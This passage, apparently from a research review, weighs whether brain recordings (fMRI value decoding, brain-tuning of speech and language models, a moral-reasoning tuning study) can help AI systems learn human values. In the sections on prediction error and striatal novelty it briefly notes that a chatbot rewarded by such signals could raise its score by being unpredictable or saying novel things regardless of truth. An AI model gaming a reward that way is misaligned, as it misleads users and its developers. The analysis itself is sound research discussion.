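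Neuroscientists call a single scale of value for things as different as snacks and honesty a *common currency*. Such a scale would greatly help preference inference, because a decoder calibrated only on snacks might also measure how much a person values honesty.

The signal also seems to arise when people aren't asked about their preferences. In a 2009 study by Lebreton and colleagues, people judged the age of paintings, faces and houses. Activity in their vmPFC and ventral striatum during this task correlated with the preference ratings they gave the same items in a separate task. So an annotator might reveal something about her preferences just by reading.

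*Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* tested whether brain activity follows preference or just the contents of an offer. Each option combined the same two milkshakes in varying amounts, so two options could have different contents and still be equally attractive. Activity in the ventral striatum, midbrain and orbitofrontal cortex rose for preferred combinations and did not vary between equally attractive ones. But when people bid for the combinations instead of choosing between them, the related activity was in the vmPFC and dorsal striatum. A decoder calibrated on bids might therefore read the wrong regions when someone makes a choice.

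Electrode recordings in animals are more detailed. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* notes that some orbitofrontal neurons in monkeys track the value of a juice on offer, others track the value of the juice the monkey picks, and others track which juice it picks. Electrically stimulating this area can bias the monkeys' choices, which is better evidence than a correlation that the area influences choice. But the experimenters inferred the value of each juice from the monkeys' choices, so the recordings do not provide the independent evidence of value that preference inference needs.

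### Predicting choices from people who are only looking

A correlation averaged over many volunteers does not show that anyone can read one person's preferences from brain activity. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013) tested whether this is possible. They wanted a way to value things that people rarely or never buy, such as an unspoilt coastline. Economists usually ask people what they would pay for such things, but people tend to overstate the amount and to favour whatever seems virtuous. Brain responses might be free of these biases.

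Volunteers fasted for four hours and then lay in an fMRI scanner while 100 snacks appeared on a screen, three times each, for 2.75 seconds at a time. They knew they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of some snack at the end. After the scan, the experimenters surprised them with a series of choices between pairs of snacks.

The first ten volunteers chose between 200 pairs drawn at random, so the same snack could appear in several pairs. The decoder predicted well over 80% of the choices it had not seen, which the researchers found suspiciously high and traced to the repeated snacks. If someone picks crisps over nuts and nuts over raisins, they will probably pick crisps over raisins. Each scan covered about 45,000 *voxels*, the small cubes into which fMRI divides the brain, and by chance some voxels responded to just one snack. The decoder could use those voxels to identify each snack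 and learn its place in the ranking without detecting any value signal.

For the next 17 volunteers, each snack appeared in only one of 50 pairs. The researchers fitted a decoder to 48 of a volunteer's choices, predicted the other two, and repeated this until they had predicted all 50. The decoder was a noisy-choice model with brain activity in place of utility:

log-odds of choosing A = γ₀ + γ · (response to A − response to B)

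Each response is a list of voxel readings, and γ contains one weight per voxel. The fitting method sets most of these weights to zero because 48 choices are too few to estimate thousands of them.

The decoder was right 61.3% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. It did significantly better than chance for nine volunteers but hardly worked for the other eight.

| Volunteers | Correct predictions | Decoder's average confidence |
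|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 61.3% | 72.7% |
| The nine above chance | 68.2% | 72.9% |
| The other eight | 53.5% | 72.6% |

The last column is more worrying for an AI system, because the decoder was as confident about the people it couldn't read as about those it could. An assistant that asked its user only when it was unsure would ask these eight people no more often than the other nine. Developers could test the decoder against each person's real choices and leave out those for whom it fails, but the system would then learn from only about half of the volunteers. The 68.2% is also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the nine by their results.

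Among the nine, higher confidence did go with higher accuracy. The decoder's least confident predictions, which averaged 54% confidence, were right 57% of the time. Its most confident predictions, at 93%, were right 84% of the time.

Smith and colleagues also tried predicting how much a whole group would like each snack on average. This worked better, even with the eight difficult volunteers included, and a model fitted to one group had moderate success with another. The average is often enough for economists, but an assistant advising one person needs to know what that person likes.

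Accuracy fell when the researchers used only the value regions, the vmPFC and ventral striatum, where fMRI signals are relatively noisy. They point out that attention and arousal also correlate with value, so voxels across the brain can help predict a choice. Including those voxels improves prediction but makes the decoder a worse measure of value. An alarming headline holds people's attention, for example, so a decoder that partly measures attention may classify it as something they like.

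Leaving aside the constant γ₀, the decoder's formula gives every snack a score and compares the scores. Because scores can always be ranked, a decoder of this form would never reveal circular preferences, such as those of the man choosing between work, the pub and the hospital, however clearly his brain registered the conflict.

### Separating noise in the scanner from noise in the person

Webb and colleagues asked why predictions from brain activity are so weak. They reanalysed an experiment in which 12 people were scanned while looking at 20 items, including CDs and lottery tickets. The experimenters measured the brain's response to each item 11 times over about an hour. Afterwards, each person chose between the items in all 190 possible pairs, twice, and the two choices differed for 9.3% of the pairs.

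In the *neural random utility model* that Webb and colleagues propose, an option's value v fluctuates from moment to moment. The brain then compares the options, and the comparison adds noise of its own, η. The person picks the option with the higher total:

u = v + η

The scanner records neither of these directly. It gives a reading B, which includes measurement error μ:

B = a + b·v + μ

The model predicts more reliable choices when the difference between two readings is larger, and the data fit this prediction. People were more likely to choose the item with the stronger response in the medial prefrontal cortex or striatum, and less likely to switch when the two responses were further apart. Repairing inconsistent preferences with Hodge decomposition requires a measure of how strong each preference is. These results are some evidence that brain activity carries that information, on a scale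 that stays stable for at least an hour.

The scale is very hard to measure. Webb and colleagues attribute over 95% of the variance in their model to measurement error, though they regard this as an upper bound. This error makes the link between brain activity and choice look weaker than it is. They could only partly correct for it, but doing so made the estimated link about five times as strong.

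The lottery tickets show how large the distortion can be. Each ticket had a 50% chance of paying out, with prizes from $10 to $30. Everyone in the experiment preferred a larger prize to the $10 one. Using medial prefrontal activity, the uncorrected model predicted that demand would rise by 2% for the larger prizes, and the corrected model predicted about 10%. Predictions from striatal activity were closer, at 5% uncorrected and about 20% corrected. Even after correction, a system relying on these readings would badly underestimate the preference.

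When the man who picks A over B 70% of the time picks B, the choice is a slip if variation in η caused it, but if variation in v caused it, he valued B more at that moment. Webb and colleagues couldn't separate the two with their data. They cite research on perception suggesting that less than 10% of the variability comes from the later stages of a decision, which would mean that most of his choices of B reflected what he valued at the time.

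That conclusion needs some caution, because perception experiments have right answers, unlike choices between snacks. The value signal may also fluctuate for poor reasons. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* lists wandering attention, rules of thumb and noisy neurons among the possible causes, and few people would want an assistant to respect all of these.

### Brain recordings against simple ratings

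Smith and colleagues collected ratings from their volunteers but deliberately left open whether brain data adds anything to what people say. Webb and colleagues came closer to a comparison by predicting the same choices from medial prefrontal activity, from the items' prices and average star ratings on Amazon, and from all of these together.

| Evidence | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
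| Brain activity | 57.9–60.3% |
| Price and Amazon stars | 64.5–65.4% |
| All of these | 69.6–71.0% |

The ranges reflect different ways of analysing and scoring the predictions. The figures are for predictions of the same choices used to fit the models, though Webb and colleagues report that their findings held up when they set aside half of the data for testing.

So 11 scans of a person's response to an item predicted that person's choices less well than strangers' ratings of the item did. The last row is more encouraging, because it suggests that the scans contained information that the price and star ratings lacked. But neither the price nor the star ratings came from the person making the choice. The obvious comparison is with that person's own rating, which takes a few seconds to give.

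Speed dating provides a test of that kind. In *The role of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in automatic formation of impression*, people saw faces in a scanner, reported their impressions and later chose among partners at a speed-dating event. Their reports predicted their choices. Activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum did not, whether analyzed alone or alongside the reports. This is one noisy study, and a null result from fMRI is weak evidence that a signal is absent. Still, people's reports were the better predictor of a decision that matters more to them than choosing a snack.

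Brain activity has done better at forecasting crowds. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, people in a scanner decided whether to fund real crowdfunding projects. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and medial prefrontal cortex was higher for projects they went on to fund. Activity in the nucleus accumbens also forecast which projects would succeed online, while the volunteers' own choices did not. Perhaps this activity reflects a first reaction that many people share, before personal considerations affect the decision. That would be useful to a company launching a product, but someone trying to learn an individual's values might be more interested in the personal considerations.

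### Whether there is a value to read

All these studies assume that the brain assigns values to options. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not represent economic value at all, and some ways of choosing don't require it. A woman looking for a flat might discard everything above her budget and then take whichever remaining flat is closest to work, without ever giving any flat an overall value. An economist could still assign values that fit her choices, and a neuroscientist would probably find brain activity that correlates with those values, since price and distance both matter to her.

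According to *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions*, studies that assume the brain encodes subjective value often did not test whether another model of the decision would explain the activity better. Those that did test other models considered only ones in which people compare the options' overall values.

Experiments that interfere with the brain give conflicting evidence about whether it computes value. Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex can change an animal's choices, as value theorists would expect. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that shutting down part of the region left choices unchanged. Other studies of damage and inactivation have also had mixed results, and *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that signals resembling value appear in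 several other regions. These findings are consistent with a brain that computes value in many places, but also with one that computes other things that correlate with value.

If Hayden and Niv are right, a decoder could still predict choices, since Smith and colleagues didn't need their voxels to represent value. But it would have trouble with new situations. Suppose a decoder has learned to score flats from the woman's brain activity, and then her salary doubles. Her rule stays the same, but the budget in it has changed, and the old scores don't show how the new ones should differ. Preference inference was supposed to handle this kind of case better than imitation. The argument doesn't directly undermine neural imitation, which doesn't depend on the activity representing value, though an imitator would also have to learn her rule to cope with the higher salary.

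### Wanting, liking and expecting

Even if the brain does represent value, a decoder's developers would still have to establish which kind of value it had found. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes *wanting*, the pull towards a reward, from *liking*, the pleasure of having it. The two usually occur together, but not always. For example, a man may reach for his phone forty times in an evening and enjoy almost none of what he sees. A system that treated wanting as his values would make the phone more compelling. A system that treated liking as his values might suggest he put the phone away, but it would undervalue things he cares about and doesn't enjoy, such as sitting with a friend who is ill.

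*Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of what happens after damage to the vmPFC, draws a related distinction based on timing. Researchers have measured *decision value* while people choose, *anticipated value* as they learn what to expect, and *experienced value* when the reward arrives. A decoder calibrated at one of these stages may not be valid at another. This matters for chatbots because a user's response on opening a reply may have little to do with how she feels after reading it.

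In *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, Bucher, Yan and colleagues treat activity in the ventral striatum as a reward prediction error, which reflects value only relative to what the person expected. Prediction error can be hard to distinguish from value in the usual experiment. When snacks appear in random order, a volunteer can expect only an average snack, so the prediction error for each picture is the snack's value minus a constant, and the two descriptions fit the data equally well.

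At home, prediction errors would not track how much a person values something. A woman whose husband brings her coffee every morning may value this more than almost anything else in her day, but because she expects it, it would produce little or no prediction error. An unexpected biscuit from a colleague would produce a larger one. A system that treated prediction error as a measure of value would infer that she prefers the biscuit, and it could raise its score by being unpredictable.

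The signal also depends on the state of the body, as in the example of the thirsty man. *Reward activity in ventral pallidum tracks satiety-sensitive preference* reports that in rats, the activity of neurons in the ventral pallidum, another reward region, changes with a preference that shifts as the animal becomes full.

### Working backwards from an active region

Many claims about what a person is thinking or feeling rest on *reverse inference*, which means concluding from activity in a brain region that a particular mental process is occurring. The conclusion follows only if the region is seldom active for other reasons. Suppose a reader values 20 out of 100 replies, and a region responds to 80% of the replies she values and 30% of the rest. It then responds to 16 replies she values and 24 she doesn't. Although the region is more than twice as likely to respond to a reply she values, 60%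 of its responses are to replies she doesn't value.

Novelty is one of the other reasons the striatum becomes active. Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008), in *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, had people choose between options whose familiarity didn't affect the outcome. They still favored unfamiliar options, and striatal activity accompanied this tendency and predicted who was most susceptible to it. If the valuation signal that Donoso would add to RLHF came from the striatum, a chatbot could earn some of its reward by saying something new, whether or not it was true or useful.

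When people choose healthy food over tasty food, activity often rises in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, and some researchers have taken this as a sign of self-control. *Evidence accumulation, not 'self-control', explains dorsolateral prefrontal activation during normative choice* attributes it to the gradual weighing of evidence, which takes more work when taste and health conflict. A developer might well want to use this activity to tell whether a smoker who lights up in a bar is acting against his better judgement. But if the activity reflects how hard the choice is, the system would treat difficult decisions as signs of self-control.

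Developers can reduce the problem by fitting a decoder to patterns across many voxels, using examples whose meaning they already know, instead of relying on one region, as Smith and colleagues did. But the decoder will use anything that distinguishes the examples, so value has to vary independently of novelty, effort and surprise in those examples. If the valued replies are always surprising, the decoder cannot distinguish value from surprise.

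### How people learn from each other's choices

People face a version of the same problem when they watch someone else choose. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017) studied whether people solve it by copying or by inference. Their question resembles the comparison between imitation and preference inference that is missing for AI systems, but the set-up was different.

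The 43 volunteers first learned the food preferences of two other people, one with tastes like theirs and one with different tastes. They then watched both people play slot machines that paid out in food, but never saw what came out. From time to time the volunteers had to pick a machine for themselves, knowing they might have to eat the result. So they knew the players' preferences and had to infer what was in the machines.

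Copying the player works if the volunteer has the same tastes. If their tastes are opposite, doing the reverse sometimes fails. For example, the player's enjoyment of crisps, nuts and raisins might be 3, 2 and 0, and the volunteer's 0, 2 and 3. One machine always pays nuts, and another pays crisps half the time and raisins the other half. Both people would get 2 from the first machine and an average of 1.5 from the second, so both should prefer the first. A volunteer who did the reverse of the player would choose the second machine, but could avoid this mistake by working out what each machine contains.

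Collette and colleagues fitted several models to the volunteers' choices, including an imitation model that could reverse what it had copied. The inference model fitted best overall and for almost every volunteer. The difference was clearest in how often volunteers chose the middle-ranked machine after watching the player with different tastes. While volunteers watched, activity in their *dorsomedial prefrontal cortex*, higher up in the frontal lobe than the vmPFC, tracked how good each chosen machine was for the player. The researchers found no region that tracked how good it was for the volunteer.

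This last finding suggests that preference inference could mistake other people's values for the annotator's own. An annotator who wonders whether other users would like a reply could produce a value signal that reflects their tastes, and a decoder that can't distinguish their tastes from hers would record it as her preference.

The experiment shows that people can do more than copy when copying would serve them badly. It is much weaker evidence about which method suits a machine. The volunteers needed inference because they wanted something different from the player they were watching. An assistant acting for a user is supposed to want what the user wants, which resembles the case where plain copying works. It needs to do more than copy when its options differ from the user's or when the user makes mistakes. The volunteers also knew the players' preferences from the start, whereas an AI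 system would have to discover them. They had no brain recordings to work from, so imitation in this study meant copying actions, not neural responses.

### From snacks to moral values

These experiments often use food and money because the experimenters can hand over the chosen snack or pay out the lottery. This gives volunteers a reason to choose carefully, and their choices can be used to check the decoder. Experimenters cannot deliver a fairer legal system, or a promise kept 20 years from now, in the same way. The meta-analyses do include donations and political preferences, so the evidence covers more than snacks. But a small donation is still a decision with a clear outcome that a person can consider in a few seconds.

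Moral and long-term values often concern things that are hard to show someone in a scanner. A picture of crisps represents the option quite well, but a picture of two friends doesn't show that one has kept a secret for the other since school. If the experimenters describe this in words, they record a response to the description, and the wording may affect that response as much as the friendship does.

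Smith and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection, since valuing a coastline also means predicting choices that nobody may ever observe. They replied that all applied economics involves extrapolation. They think one can be reasonably confident about cases that cannot be checked if the relationship between brain activity and choice stays the same across a wide range of cases, including some close to the one of interest. That standard is fair, but their evidence is far from meeting it, because they tested only one kind of good and their decoder failed for eight of the 17 people whose snack choices they tried to predict.

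## Experiments that train models to match brain activity

Neural imitation needs only recordings that a model can learn from, so researchers don't have to find a value signal. Most of the research uses recordings of people listening to or reading stories.

In 2018, Fong and colleagues used brain recordings to improve a conventional image classifier. A year later, Toneva and Wehbe were among several teams to find that activity inside language models partly predicts activity in the brains of people reading. In *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) then trained the language model BERT to predict brain recordings of people reading a chapter of a book. The tuned BERT predicted activity in language areas better than the original did, and was no worse at ordinary language tasks. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic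 Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, were the first to claim that such training made a language model better at those tasks.

### How brain-tuning works

*Brain-tuning* means training an existing model further so that its internal activity predicts recorded brain activity. Moussa and Toneva (2025) did this in four steps in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*.

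1. Present the stimulus. A volunteer in an fMRI scanner listens to autobiographical stories from a podcast, *The Moth Radio Hour*, while the scanner takes an image every two seconds. The speech model receives the same audio.
2. Align the two in time. Blood flow lags several seconds behind the neurons, so each image partly reflects what the volunteer heard a little earlier. The researchers therefore pair each image with a ten-second clip, made up of the current two seconds and the eight before them.
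3. Predict the recording. The model turns the clip into about 500 lists of 768 numbers, one for every 20 milliseconds. An added layer averages the lists and converts the result into a predicted reading for each of about 30,000 voxels.
4. Update the model. The training program compares the predictions with the real image, then adjusts both the added layer and the model itself to reduce the squared error.

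Training stops when the error on two stories set aside for this purpose no longer falls.

Researchers who only want to measure how well a model predicts brain activity fit an added layer and leave the model unchanged. They call the resulting score "brain alignment", which is unrelated to aligning AI systems with human values.

Brain-tuning of this kind drops the first term of the formula L = L(behaviour) + λ·L(neural) and trains the model only on brain data, after it has already learned its original task. The model could forget some of what it learned earlier, so researchers test it again on ordinary tasks afterwards.

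Researchers also have to choose which voxels the model is trained to match. Moussa and Toneva used areas involved in hearing and language, which did not include the vmPFC or the ventral striatum. Adding a value region might not be enough, because large regions can dominate the training. Brain alignment in the auditory cortex fell slightly after tuning, and Moussa and Toneva suggest this may be because the larger language areas outweighed it. If 300 of the 30,000 voxels came from the vmPFC and varied as much as the others, they would account for about 1% of the error, so the model could do well overall while predicting them poorly.

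### Why the controls matter

A tuned model may improve for reasons unrelated to the brain. It has had more training and processed more audio, and even shuffled brain data helped a little in the mouse experiment by Li and colleagues. So researchers need to tune a second model in the same way on brain recordings that don't match the audio.

Moussa and colleagues made this control by cutting the recordings into blocks and rearranging them. The blocks keep the noise and the slow rise and fall of real fMRI data, but the response to one passage may now be paired with a different passage. They also tuned models on three targets that involved no brain data.

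| What the model learned to predict | What the comparison tests | Performance on speech tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings matched to the audio | | Better than the original model on most tasks |
| Shuffled recordings | Whether any brain data would do | Generally worse than the original |
| Hidden parts of the same audio | Whether more audio is enough | About the same as the original |
| Activity inside a larger speech model | Whether another rich signal would do | As good as the original or better, but mostly below brain-tuning |
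| Activity inside Llama 2, a text model | Whether adding information about meaning helps | Better than the original on two tasks, and slightly ahead of brain-tuning on both |

The failure of the shuffled recordings is good evidence that the gains depend on how the brain responded to those particular stories. The last row is less favourable to brain data, because anyone can download Llama 2 without having to scan volunteers.

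### What improved in speech models

Moussa and colleagues used brain recordings from eight people, who each heard 27 stories lasting 6.4 hours in total. For each person, they tuned separate copies of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the part of Whisper that processes audio. Each model had about 90 million parameters.

Tuning raised brain alignment in language areas by about 30% for wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, measured on a story the models had not trained on and adjusted for the noise ceiling. It made no significant difference for Whisper, or in the primary auditory areas for any model. In the language areas, all three models' predictions of the recordings depended less on basic features of sound after tuning.

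The models also improved on five of six speech tasks. The researchers interpret this as better understanding of meaning, and some of the evidence supports them. The models got better at matching spoken requests such as "Wake me up at eight o'clock" to one of 46 actions. In the later layers of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, words with related meanings, such as "divine" and "god", moved closer together relative to words that only sound alike, such as "divine" and "divide".

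But the largest gains came on two tasks less obviously connected to meaning. One was identifying which of 39 speech sounds a clip contained, and the other was distinguishing three types of sentence in a standard speech collection. Because training on text models also helped with these tasks, the researchers argue that they benefit from knowledge of meaning. This evidence is indirect, since a text model's activity may contain other useful information.

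Recognising emotions in actors' voices was the only one of the six tasks that didn't clearly benefit, with one model improving slightly and two getting slightly worse. It is probably also the task closest to values. The researchers consider it the least dependent on meaning, because tone of voice reveals so much, and they did not tune the models on brain regions chosen for their role in emotion. Still, a model can learn more from the brain about what a sentence means without learning more about how the speaker feels.

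The gains grew with the amount of brain data but shrank as the models got larger. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to improve a modern chatbot this way, because chatbots run on far larger language models than these. Larger models may just need more brain data, but they may also have already learned from text and audio most of what they could learn from these recordings.

### Tuning on several people at once

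Three people in the same collection had each heard 84 stories, or about 16 hours. Moussa and Toneva tuned one shared model on scans from all three and tested it on the other five people. For those five, the shared model matched the original model's best brain alignment with about a fifth as much scanning data. A model tuned on just one person needed roughly twice as much data as the shared model. With all the data, the shared model's brain alignment was up to 50% higher than the original's. It also predicted the brain activity of 16 new people listening to a different story nearly as well as a model tuned on those 16.

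With less than about six hours of tuning audio, the shared and single-person models performed about equally well on new people. With more audio, the shared model kept improving while the single-person models levelled off. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use brain data from a few people to build a model for many.

However, the shared model achieves this by learning what listeners have in common. It receives only the audio and has one added layer for everybody, so it has to make the same prediction for all three. Suppose their readings for one voxel are 1, 2 and 6. The single prediction with the lowest total squared error is their average, 3. In general, for a prediction f, readings yᵢ from n people and their average ȳ,

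Σ(f − yᵢ)² = n·(f − ȳ)² + a constant

The researchers report that training on each person's response in turn worked better than training on the average response, and suggest that averaging discards information from individuals. But by this formula, both methods train the model toward the same prediction, so the advantage probably comes from the way training proceeds. The researchers also tried giving each person a separate layer, which worked less well.

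Learning the common response makes sense for the meaning of a story, which most listeners understand in much the same way, but less sense for values, because it hides disagreement just as imitating an "average brain" would. Any model has this problem if its inputs don't identify the person whose response it is predicting.

Moussa and Toneva tested the shared model on the speech-sound and sentence-type tasks. Its performance improved with more brain data until, with about 48 hours of recordings from three people, it did about as well as a model tuned on the activity of Llama 2, an existing text model.

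### Bilingual readers

Brain-tuning has also produced gains in text models. For an early short paper, *Inducing bias from bilingual brains into language models*, Negi, Oota and Deniz (2025) scanned six native Mandarin speakers who were fluent in English while each read 11 stories in both languages, one word at a time. They tuned an English and a Chinese version of BERT on the scans from seven of the stories, separately for each person and language, then tested the models on standard sets of language tasks.

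They reported that the English model improved on nine of ten English tasks, and the Chinese model on six of seven Chinese tasks. But five of the nine English gains were smaller than 0.35 points, and the average change across the ten tasks was about 0.6 points. These totals also treat ties as improvements. The Chinese model improved on four tasks, tied on two and did worse on one.

The researchers then tested whether the benefit carried over to the other language. After they tuned the Chinese model, English scores rose on six tasks, fell on three and tied on one. In the other direction, Chinese scores rose on two tasks, fell on three and tied on two, which is little evidence of a benefit. The short paper does not report a control with shuffled recordings.

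*Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models* (Negi, Oota and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by the same group, added models that already handled several languages. In their conference slides, Negi and colleagues report that these models improved on eight of nine English tasks and all seven Chinese tasks when tuned and tested in the same language. They also report that bilingual readers' recordings worked better than monolingual readers' in six of seven comparisons. This control is useful because both sets of recordings are real brain data, so a general benefit from brain data would not explain the difference, though the sets could still differ in quality or in some other way. Counting improved tasks also treats a gain of 0.04 points the same as one of 2 points.

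One of the English tasks in the short paper, judging whether a film reviewer liked the film, is somewhat related to values. The English model's score on it rose from 92.1 to 93.1. But the task tests understanding of opinions expressed in words, which language models already understand well.

Some of this research aims mainly to build better models of the brain, rather than to improve AI. Bilgin, St-Laurent and colleagues (2025) present the method this way in *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning of Language Models Leads to More Powerful and Generalizable Models*. A model could serve that purpose very well without being any better at tasks people want done.

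### The moral-reasoning experiment

All these gains concern speech and language. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, the closest test of neural imitation on values, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tried to improve language models' moral judgements with fMRI recordings of people making such judgements. A longer blog post about the project, *Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs*, says they hoped to show that the recordings added something beyond the moral ratings the same people had given.

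The recordings came from a 2013 study by Koster-Hale and colleagues. Volunteers read short scenarios describing moral, immoral and neutral actions, then rated how moral each action was from 1 to 4. The raw scans could contain 200,000 voxels or more, included artefacts from eyes, noses and skulls, and varied in size with the volunteers' heads. The team gave up on the raw data and used a version that another laboratory had already reduced to 1,024 numbers per image, each summarising one brain region.

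Several brain images were recorded while a volunteer read a scenario, and nobody knew which one best captured the moral judgement. The team tried the average of all the images, the middle one, one near the end, and four that matched the ends of the scenario's four sentences. The image near the end tended to give the best results.

They used four language models with between 108 million and about 860 million parameters. Each model condensed a scenario into a single list of numbers, from which an added layer predicted the 1,024 brain readings. A second added layer judged actions from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions on which guessing scores 50%. They trained some models only on ETHICS and others on both ETHICS and the brain data, either together or one after the other. Training on both applies the two-part formula for neural imitation to moral judgement, with ETHICS providing the behavioural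 loss.

The table gives average accuracy on the main ETHICS test.

| Model | ETHICS only | ETHICS and brain data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% | 57.0% | −1.3 |
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% | +2.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% | +1.6 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% | −11.2 |

Karpov and colleagues concluded that the brain data did not produce a consistent improvement. The differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. For example, in the blog post, which includes a different set of runs, RoBERTa-large scores 78.6% without brain data and 71.3% with it, the reverse of the result in the table.

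The large difference for DeBERTa probably reflects failed training runs rather than harm from the brain data. Only three of its runs used ETHICS alone, and the best scored 92.3%. The average was 64.1%, so the other two must have averaged 50%, which is no better than guessing and suggests they learned nothing. Averages like these depend mostly on how often training failed, so they could easily hide a small benefit from the brain data.

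### Why the null result is hard to interpret

The experiment failed at the brain-tuning step, earlier than the ETHICS scores suggest. If brain-tuning had worked, the tuned models should have predicted new brain recordings better than the originals. Karpov and colleagues found no significant improvement in the correlation between predicted and recorded activity for any model.

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning on ETHICS and brain data |
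|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 0.271 | 0.273 |

The team also looked separately at regions associated with moral reasoning and with understanding other people's minds. They used visual regions as a control, since tuning on moral judgements shouldn't improve predictions there. The tuned models did no better in the regions of interest than in the control regions.

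In reply to a reader of the blog post, a team member said the models had not become more correlated with the brain data. So the project can't show whether a model that did imitate people's moral responses would make better moral judgements. It does show that methods like those that worked for stories don't automatically work for moral scenarios.

There are several possible reasons. The team suspected that they had too little data and that a single list of numbers was too narrow to learn from tens of thousands of voxels. They used the reduced version partly because of this, but the reduction may itself have removed useful detail. They also copied activity from the whole brain rather than focusing on regions relevant to moral judgement.

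ETHICS would have been an imperfect test even if the tuning had worked, because it measures agreement with common moral judgements, which the volunteers may not have shared. If a volunteer saw nothing wrong with an accidental harm that most people condemn, a model that imitated her well could score lower as a result. In the blog post, the team acknowledges that no volunteer's moral judgements were always correct, and says it valued the recordings as examples of how brains ordinarily respond to moral scenarios.

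The team could have tested the models on the volunteers' own ratings instead. One model would have learned from a person's ratings alone, another from the ratings and the brain recordings, and both would have predicted how that person rates new scenarios. Comparing their predictions would have shown whether the recordings contain information about the person's values that the ratings don't. The team adapted their code to use the ratings but did not run the experiment.

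They concluded that their result is not very strong evidence that brain data can't help with alignment, though it made them somewhat more pessimistic, partly about the task's difficulty. That seems right, because the result would be stronger evidence if the models had learned to predict the moral recordings and still not improved.

### What better recordings might change

Mineault and colleagues also suggest that the moral-reasoning project may have had too little data. They call the speech results highly promising but say they have not yet seen a clear demonstration of brain-tuning that is directly relevant to AI safety.

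They expect brain data to be most useful where people find it hard to label examples or explain what they did, including moral judgements, complex emotions and long-term decisions. It might also help when researchers care about a hidden state that behaviour can misrepresent, such as a person's motives. For example, two colleagues may praise a presentation in the same words when only one means it. But training a model to predict both their recordings wouldn't reveal which pattern goes with sincerity, so this use requires grounding.

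To overcome the noise, Mineault and colleagues recommend recording a small number of people for at least tens of hours each, and ideally hundreds. One project has recorded people watching six seasons of the sitcom *Friends*, about 50 hours, and early results suggest that speech and audio models may benefit. For cooperation and ethical behaviour, Mineault and colleagues suggest recording people playing complex games such as Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and can betray one another. They knew of no attempt to tune a model on existing game recordings. Donoso would instead save scarce recordings for a few training steps where they might matter most.

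Recording a few people for a long time works well if everyone's brain handles the material similarly, as the speech results suggest for stories. For values, it would produce detailed information about very few people. A model tuned on 300 hours from three volunteers might predict their responses to a broken promise very well but other people's poorly. Developers would need many volunteers to learn how values vary, and many hours from each to overcome the noise.

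Before anyone collects brain data on a large scale, Mineault and colleagues want researchers to show that it is more informative or cheaper than behavioural data.

Electrodes inside the brain could provide cleaner signals than fMRI. Aquino and colleagues (2025) used recordings from such electrodes to guide a decision model. This kind of model is more closely related to choice than a speech model is, but it doesn't necessarily represent anyone's moral or long-term values.

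### Human-like concepts without brain recordings

Long's hope was that brain data would lead models to use more human concepts. Wynn and colleagues (2024) found some evidence that human-like representations help a system learn human values, but they used people's judgements of how similar things are, not brain data.

An example shows why this might work. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that her brother was wrong to break a promise to a friend. A system that groups situations as people do will treat breaking a promise to a colleague as similar, and predict that she would disapprove of that too. One that groups them by their wording might instead treat having lunch with a friend as similar, and would need many more examples to learn what she objects to.

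Similarity judgements are also easy to collect. Mineault and colleagues describe research in which people judged how similar images were. A model trained on their judgements then produced a much larger set of human-like judgements for training vision models. The resulting vision models learned new categories from fewer examples and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of images.

Together with the speech experiments, the finding by Wynn and colleagues suggests a more modest use for neural imitation. Developers could tune a model on brain recordings to give it more humanlike concepts, then teach it a person's values by inferring preferences from ordinary ratings or choices. With this tuning, the person might need to give fewer ratings.

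The evidence for this combination is incomplete. Brain-tuning has improved how models represent speech and language, and similarity judgements have helped systems learn values, but learning to predict brain responses to podcast stories may not improve the concepts that matter for values. The moral-reasoning project tried more relevant recordings, but its models did not learn to predict them. Researchers would also have to compare brain-tuning with asking people which situations seem alike, which may produce the same concepts without a scanner.

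## Experiments that use decoded brain signals as feedback

In brain-tuning, the model learns from recordings that nobody has interpreted. Other researchers interpret the recording first and then use the interpretation as feedback. The method has three steps:

1. Record a person's reaction to something a machine has done.
2. Decode the reaction into an error flag, a score or a preference between two options.
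3. Train the machine on that label, much as RLHF trains a chatbot on ratings.

The machine learns only from a label decoded from the brain recording, such as "error, 80% likely". It would learn the same thing if the label came from someone pressing a button. This makes the method a form of preference inference, so experimenters must first establish what the decoder's labels mean, for example by using reactions to deliberate mistakes or to images the person has rated. A label based on reactions to a robot's mistakes may not mean the same thing when someone reads a false sentence.

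A single label also doesn't establish a consistent preference. Suppose a robot is laying a table, and a woman's recording shows an error response as it puts a glass near the edge. The label doesn't show whether she objects to the position, the speed or the choice of glass, or whether she would rather have the glass there than have the robot stop and ask. Working out her preferences would take many labels from different circumstances, and some would conflict. The robot experiments avoid this problem by turning each label into a number and adding the numbers up, which assumes that the numbers are all on the same scale.

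### Robots that learn from error responses

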